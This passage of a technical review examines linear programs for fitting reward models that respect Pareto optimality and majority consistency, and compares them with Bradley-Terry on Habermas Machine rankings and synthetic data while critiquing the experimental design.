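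Nasipuri and colleagues also construct profiles that need at least half as much slack. They place the candidates so close together that no permitted θ separates any two by more than η/2, so slack must add at least η/2 between each pair of neighbours in the ranking.

They point out that the total stays bounded as m grows if η is at most about 1/m². But a small total is informative only relative to η, because η sets the scale. If θ and some slacks meet the constraints with margin η, then θ/2 and half of each slack meet them with margin η/2 and give the same ranking.

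Positive slack does not prove that a ranking is infeasible either. In the earlier near-copy example, the majority ranking a ≻ b ≻ c′ ≻ c is feasible, but c′ and c are so close that no permitted θ gives all the required gaps a size above 0.005. A margin of 0.01 therefore forces some slack. Nasipuri and colleagues prove the general version: for a feasible set of constraints, the optimal slack is zero exactly when η is no larger than the best margin a permitted θ can reach. (The Gordan certificate described earlier tests feasibility without depending on η.)

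### Choosing θ for deployment

Slacks are defined only for particular candidates, so the unseen responses a reward model must score have none. A developer can therefore deploy only θ, but the axioms hold only for θ and the slacks together.

The second program tries to keep θ itself close to the constraints. It minimises

Σ|ε_c| + λ Σ max(0, η − ⟨θ, x_a − x_b⟩),

where the second sum runs over the constrained pairs. It measures how far the linear part falls short of the margin on each pair. This is a hinge loss on majority labels, so the second program comes close to the majority-based fitting that Ge and colleagues analysed.

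Raising λ never increases the total shortfall. To see this, let S₁ and H₁ be the optimal slack and shortfall for λ₁, and S₂ and H₂ those for a larger λ₂. Each solution is at least as good as the other for its own λ:

S₁ + λ₁H₁ ≤ S₂ + λ₁H₂ and S₂ + λ₂H₂ ≤ S₁ + λ₂H₁.

Adding these inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(H₁ − H₂) ≥ 0, so H₂ ≤ H₁. The first inequality then gives S₂ ≥ S₁, so the slack either grows or stays the same. It remains below (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋, where Δ is the largest distance between two candidates in a constrained pair.

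A smaller shortfall does not guarantee fewer reversed pairs, as an example from Nasipuri and colleagues shows. Candidates c₁, c₂, c₃ and c₄ have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60. The only voter ranks c₃ ≻ c₂ ≻ c₄ ≻ c₁, so every pair is unanimous. With η = 1, three choices of θ compare as follows.

| θ | Total slack | Total shortfall | Pairs that θ alone reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
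| −1/62 | 3.03 | 5.10 | 4 of 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 6 | none, but all tie |
| 1/63 | 4.95 | 6.89 | 2 of 6 |

The first program chooses θ = −1/62, which reverses twice as many pairs as a positive θ would. Nasipuri and colleagues report that the second program, with λ = 30, switches to θ = 0.0158, or about 1/63. The program as they state it cannot do this, because −1/62 minimises each of the slack and the shortfall and is therefore optimal for every λ.

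A positive θ reverses only two pairs, but both include c₄, which is far from the other candidates, so each reversal adds a large shortfall. Pairs that are far apart have the most influence here, as they do in the Bradley-Terry fit.

If the program counts errors instead of adding up shortfalls, its answer in the example switches to θ = 1 once λ exceeds about 30.5, and the total slack rises to 64. Nasipuri and colleagues first write the program this way, with a 0-or-1 variable for each pair. They then relax the 0-or-1 condition because integer programs of this kind are too slow to solve at scale.

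No choice of λ guarantees that θ satisfies PO. Both programs treat a unanimous pair like a 3–2 majority, so when there are no cycles their output depends only on the majority results. Ge and colleagues proved that every such linear rule violates PO on some profile, and the earlier six-candidate example applies here because it has no cycles. A developer could reduce the problem by penalizing shortfalls on unanimous pairs more heavily.

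### Reversals on the Habermas Machine data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the programs on rankings from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind experiment in group deliberation. According to PrefLib, a public library of preference data, five participants gave their opinions on a topic, a language model wrote four statements to combine them, and the participants ranked the statements. The experiment then used Schulze's voting method to pick the winner. PrefLib holds 2,710 of these ranking exercises.

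For each trial, Nasipuri and colleagues drew 500 questions at random, giving 2,000 candidates. They used a pretrained sentence model to turn each question and statement into a vector of 768 numbers, and compared statements only within a question. They set η to 0.00001 and counted the pairs that θ alone reversed.

| Method | All constrained pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
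| Linear Bradley-Terry | 17.51% | 2.24% | 22.71% |
| First program | 1.59% | 0.65% | 1.91% |
| Second program | 1.39% | 0.44% | 1.72% |

The paper's "16.12%" reduction is in percentage points, from 17.51% to 1.39%. The second program therefore removed 92% of the reversals. Its advantage over the first program is much smaller than the spread between trials, which is about one percentage point for each program.

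The three columns imply that about a quarter of the constrained pairs were unanimous. Five participants choosing at random would agree on one pair in sixteen, on average. So unanimity is common enough in small groups for PO to matter, at least for statements that a model wrote to win the group's approval.

There were at most 3,000 constrained pairs, six for each question, so at most about 760 were unanimous, which is fewer than the number of features. Unless the feature differences are linearly dependent, some θ ranks every unanimous pair correctly. All three methods could therefore probably have avoided their reversals of unanimous pairs.

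### Why the comparison favours the linear programs

The paper reports reversals only on the pairs used to fit each method, and a reward with this many features can memorise a lot. It can match every possible combination of rankings on up to 256 questions. Cover's counting argument, extended to separate questions with four statements each, shows that it can still match about half of the combinations on 400 questions. (Matching half takes about 1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4, or 1.92, features per question.) At 500 questions, not far above 400, the model could come close to fitting even random rankings.

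Further runs support this reading. Nasipuri and colleagues used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to fewer features and repeated the test on 100 and 500 questions. The table gives the percentage of pairs reversed.

| Questions | Features | Features per question | Second program: all | Bradley-Terry: all | Second program: unanimous | Bradley-Terry: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
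| 100 | 25 | 0.25 | 27.95 | 31.30 | 13.69 | 14.93 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.5 | 22.76 | 27.96 | 9.97 | 11.13 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 14.51 | 23.37 | 5.91 | 5.70 |
| 500 | 150 | 0.3 | 23.48 | 25.71 | 9.26 | 8.34 |
| 500 | 250 | 0.5 | 20.60 | 23.91 | 8.04 | 6.29 |
| 500 | 500 | 1 | 13.31 | 20.50 | 5.07 | 3.34 |
| 500 | 768 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 17.51 | 0.44 | 2.24 |

The second program's error rate varies with the ratio of features to questions. It is 14.51% with 100 features for 100 questions and 13.31% with 500 features for 500 questions. We would expect this pattern if much of the fit came from memorisation. With 150 features for 500 questions, the second program's lead over Bradley-Terry shrinks to about two percentage points.

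Bradley-Terry also reversed fewer unanimous pairs in five of the nine settings tested, including all four that used 500 questions and compressed features, probably because it uses the vote counts. All five votes in a 5–0 split pull θ in the same direction, while the votes in a 3–2 split mostly cancel. The programs weight both pairs equally, which helps them match narrow majorities at the expense of unanimous ones. It is much harder to justify giving up PO than PMC, so Bradley-Terry arguably gave the better result on these runs.

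The baseline was probably weak in the 768-feature test. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted it with the general-purpose optimiser SLSQP, stopped it after at most 100 iterations, and kept every component of θ between −1 and 1. The programs work under the same limit but need reward gaps of only 0.00001, while the logistic loss favours gaps of order one or more, so the limit can restrict the Bradley-Terry fit much more. Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a limit on θ can by itself reverse a unanimous preference, even with a single voter. Nasipuri and colleagues report no run without the limit and no tuning of it, so we can't tell how many of the reversals come from the Bradley-Terry loss.

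The same caution applies to the running times. The baseline took 2,979 seconds and the second program took 722, but fitting a logistic model with 768 weights to a few thousand comparisons is a small problem for solvers designed for it.

A logistic fit to majority labels would have been a more informative baseline, because it has the same target as the programs. Bradley-Terry reverses some majorities even when rewards are unrestricted, so part of the 22.71% may not be due to linearity. Most importantly, the comparison should be repeated on questions not used for fitting. If θ from the second program also reversed fewer majorities there, that would be good evidence for the method.

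### Synthetic rankings

Nasipuri and colleagues also generated rankings by drawing random feature vectors, ranking the candidates with a random linear reward, and giving each voter a noisy copy of that ranking. They varied the noise level from 0, where every voter's ranking matches the original, to 1, where the voters' rankings are completely random.

These results are averages over 20 random seeds, with 11 voters, 50 candidates and 25 features. The second program reversed the fewest pairs of every kind. Bradley-Terry reversed substantially more, and the gap widened as the noise increased. As expected, the first program used less slack than the second.

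With 3 voters, 6 candidates and 5 features, neither program reversed any pair. A linear reward on five features can rank six candidates in general position in any order, so this result mainly confirms that the programs work as intended. In a separate test of λ, the shortfall decreased steadily as λ rose from 0 to 200, but the number of reversed pairs did not fall at every step.

These results avoid one weakness of worst-case examples, since nobody chose the feature vectors to cause a failure. But a noisy copy of a linear ranking is usually not linear. The simulations therefore mix reversals that occur because no linear reward can express the preferences with reversals that occur because the fitting rule chooses the wrong θ. Ge and colleagues' theorem concerns only the second kind.

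An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, test other losses in synthetic experiments and propose smooth versions of the Copeland and Kemeny rules. Their summary table lists the Bradley-Terry, exponential and hinge losses, and linear Kemeny, as satisfying Pareto optimality. This is incorrect for linear rewards, since Ge and colleagues give counterexamples to all four. As the smoothing and the penalty on large gaps disappear, both new losses reduce to the Kemeny objective, which counts disagreements with individual votes. In that limit, with linear rewards, they fail Pareto optimality just as linear Kemeny does.

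### Simulating the worst case

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* simulates the six-candidate construction from Ge and colleagues' proof. Sixty per cent of the voters have θ = (1, 1) and the rest have θ = (−1, 0), and every voter prefers c′ to its near-copy c. The simulation draws between 5 and 2,000 noisy comparisons for each pair, fits a linear Bradley-Terry reward, runs LCPO on the same data, and repeats this with thirty random seeds.

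At 2,000 comparisons per pair, the Bradley-Terry fit violated both PO and PMC on every seed, while LCPO violated neither on any seed. The Bradley-Terry fit failed more often as the amount of data grew. With unlimited data, it wrongly puts c above c′, but only by about 0.003, so noise in small samples sometimes produces the right order.

LCPO's perfect record on PO is less impressive, because the simulation must have specified which pair was unanimous. With noisy labels, each voter picks c′ over c at most 62% of the time, so five labels would all favour c′ in fewer than one sample in ten, yet LCPO ranked c′ above c at every sample size. PMC is a fairer test because LCPO had to estimate the majorities, and it made no errors with 100 or more comparisons per pair.

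The simulation confirms that the failure described by the theorem also occurs with finite, noisy data and an ordinary fitting procedure. It can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs elsewhere, because the candidates' positions were chosen to produce it, and the 100% rate here is compatible with a rate near zero on typical data. Both methods ranked candidate a first, which gave the worse-off group a utility of −2 either way, so the practical harm was also slight in this case.
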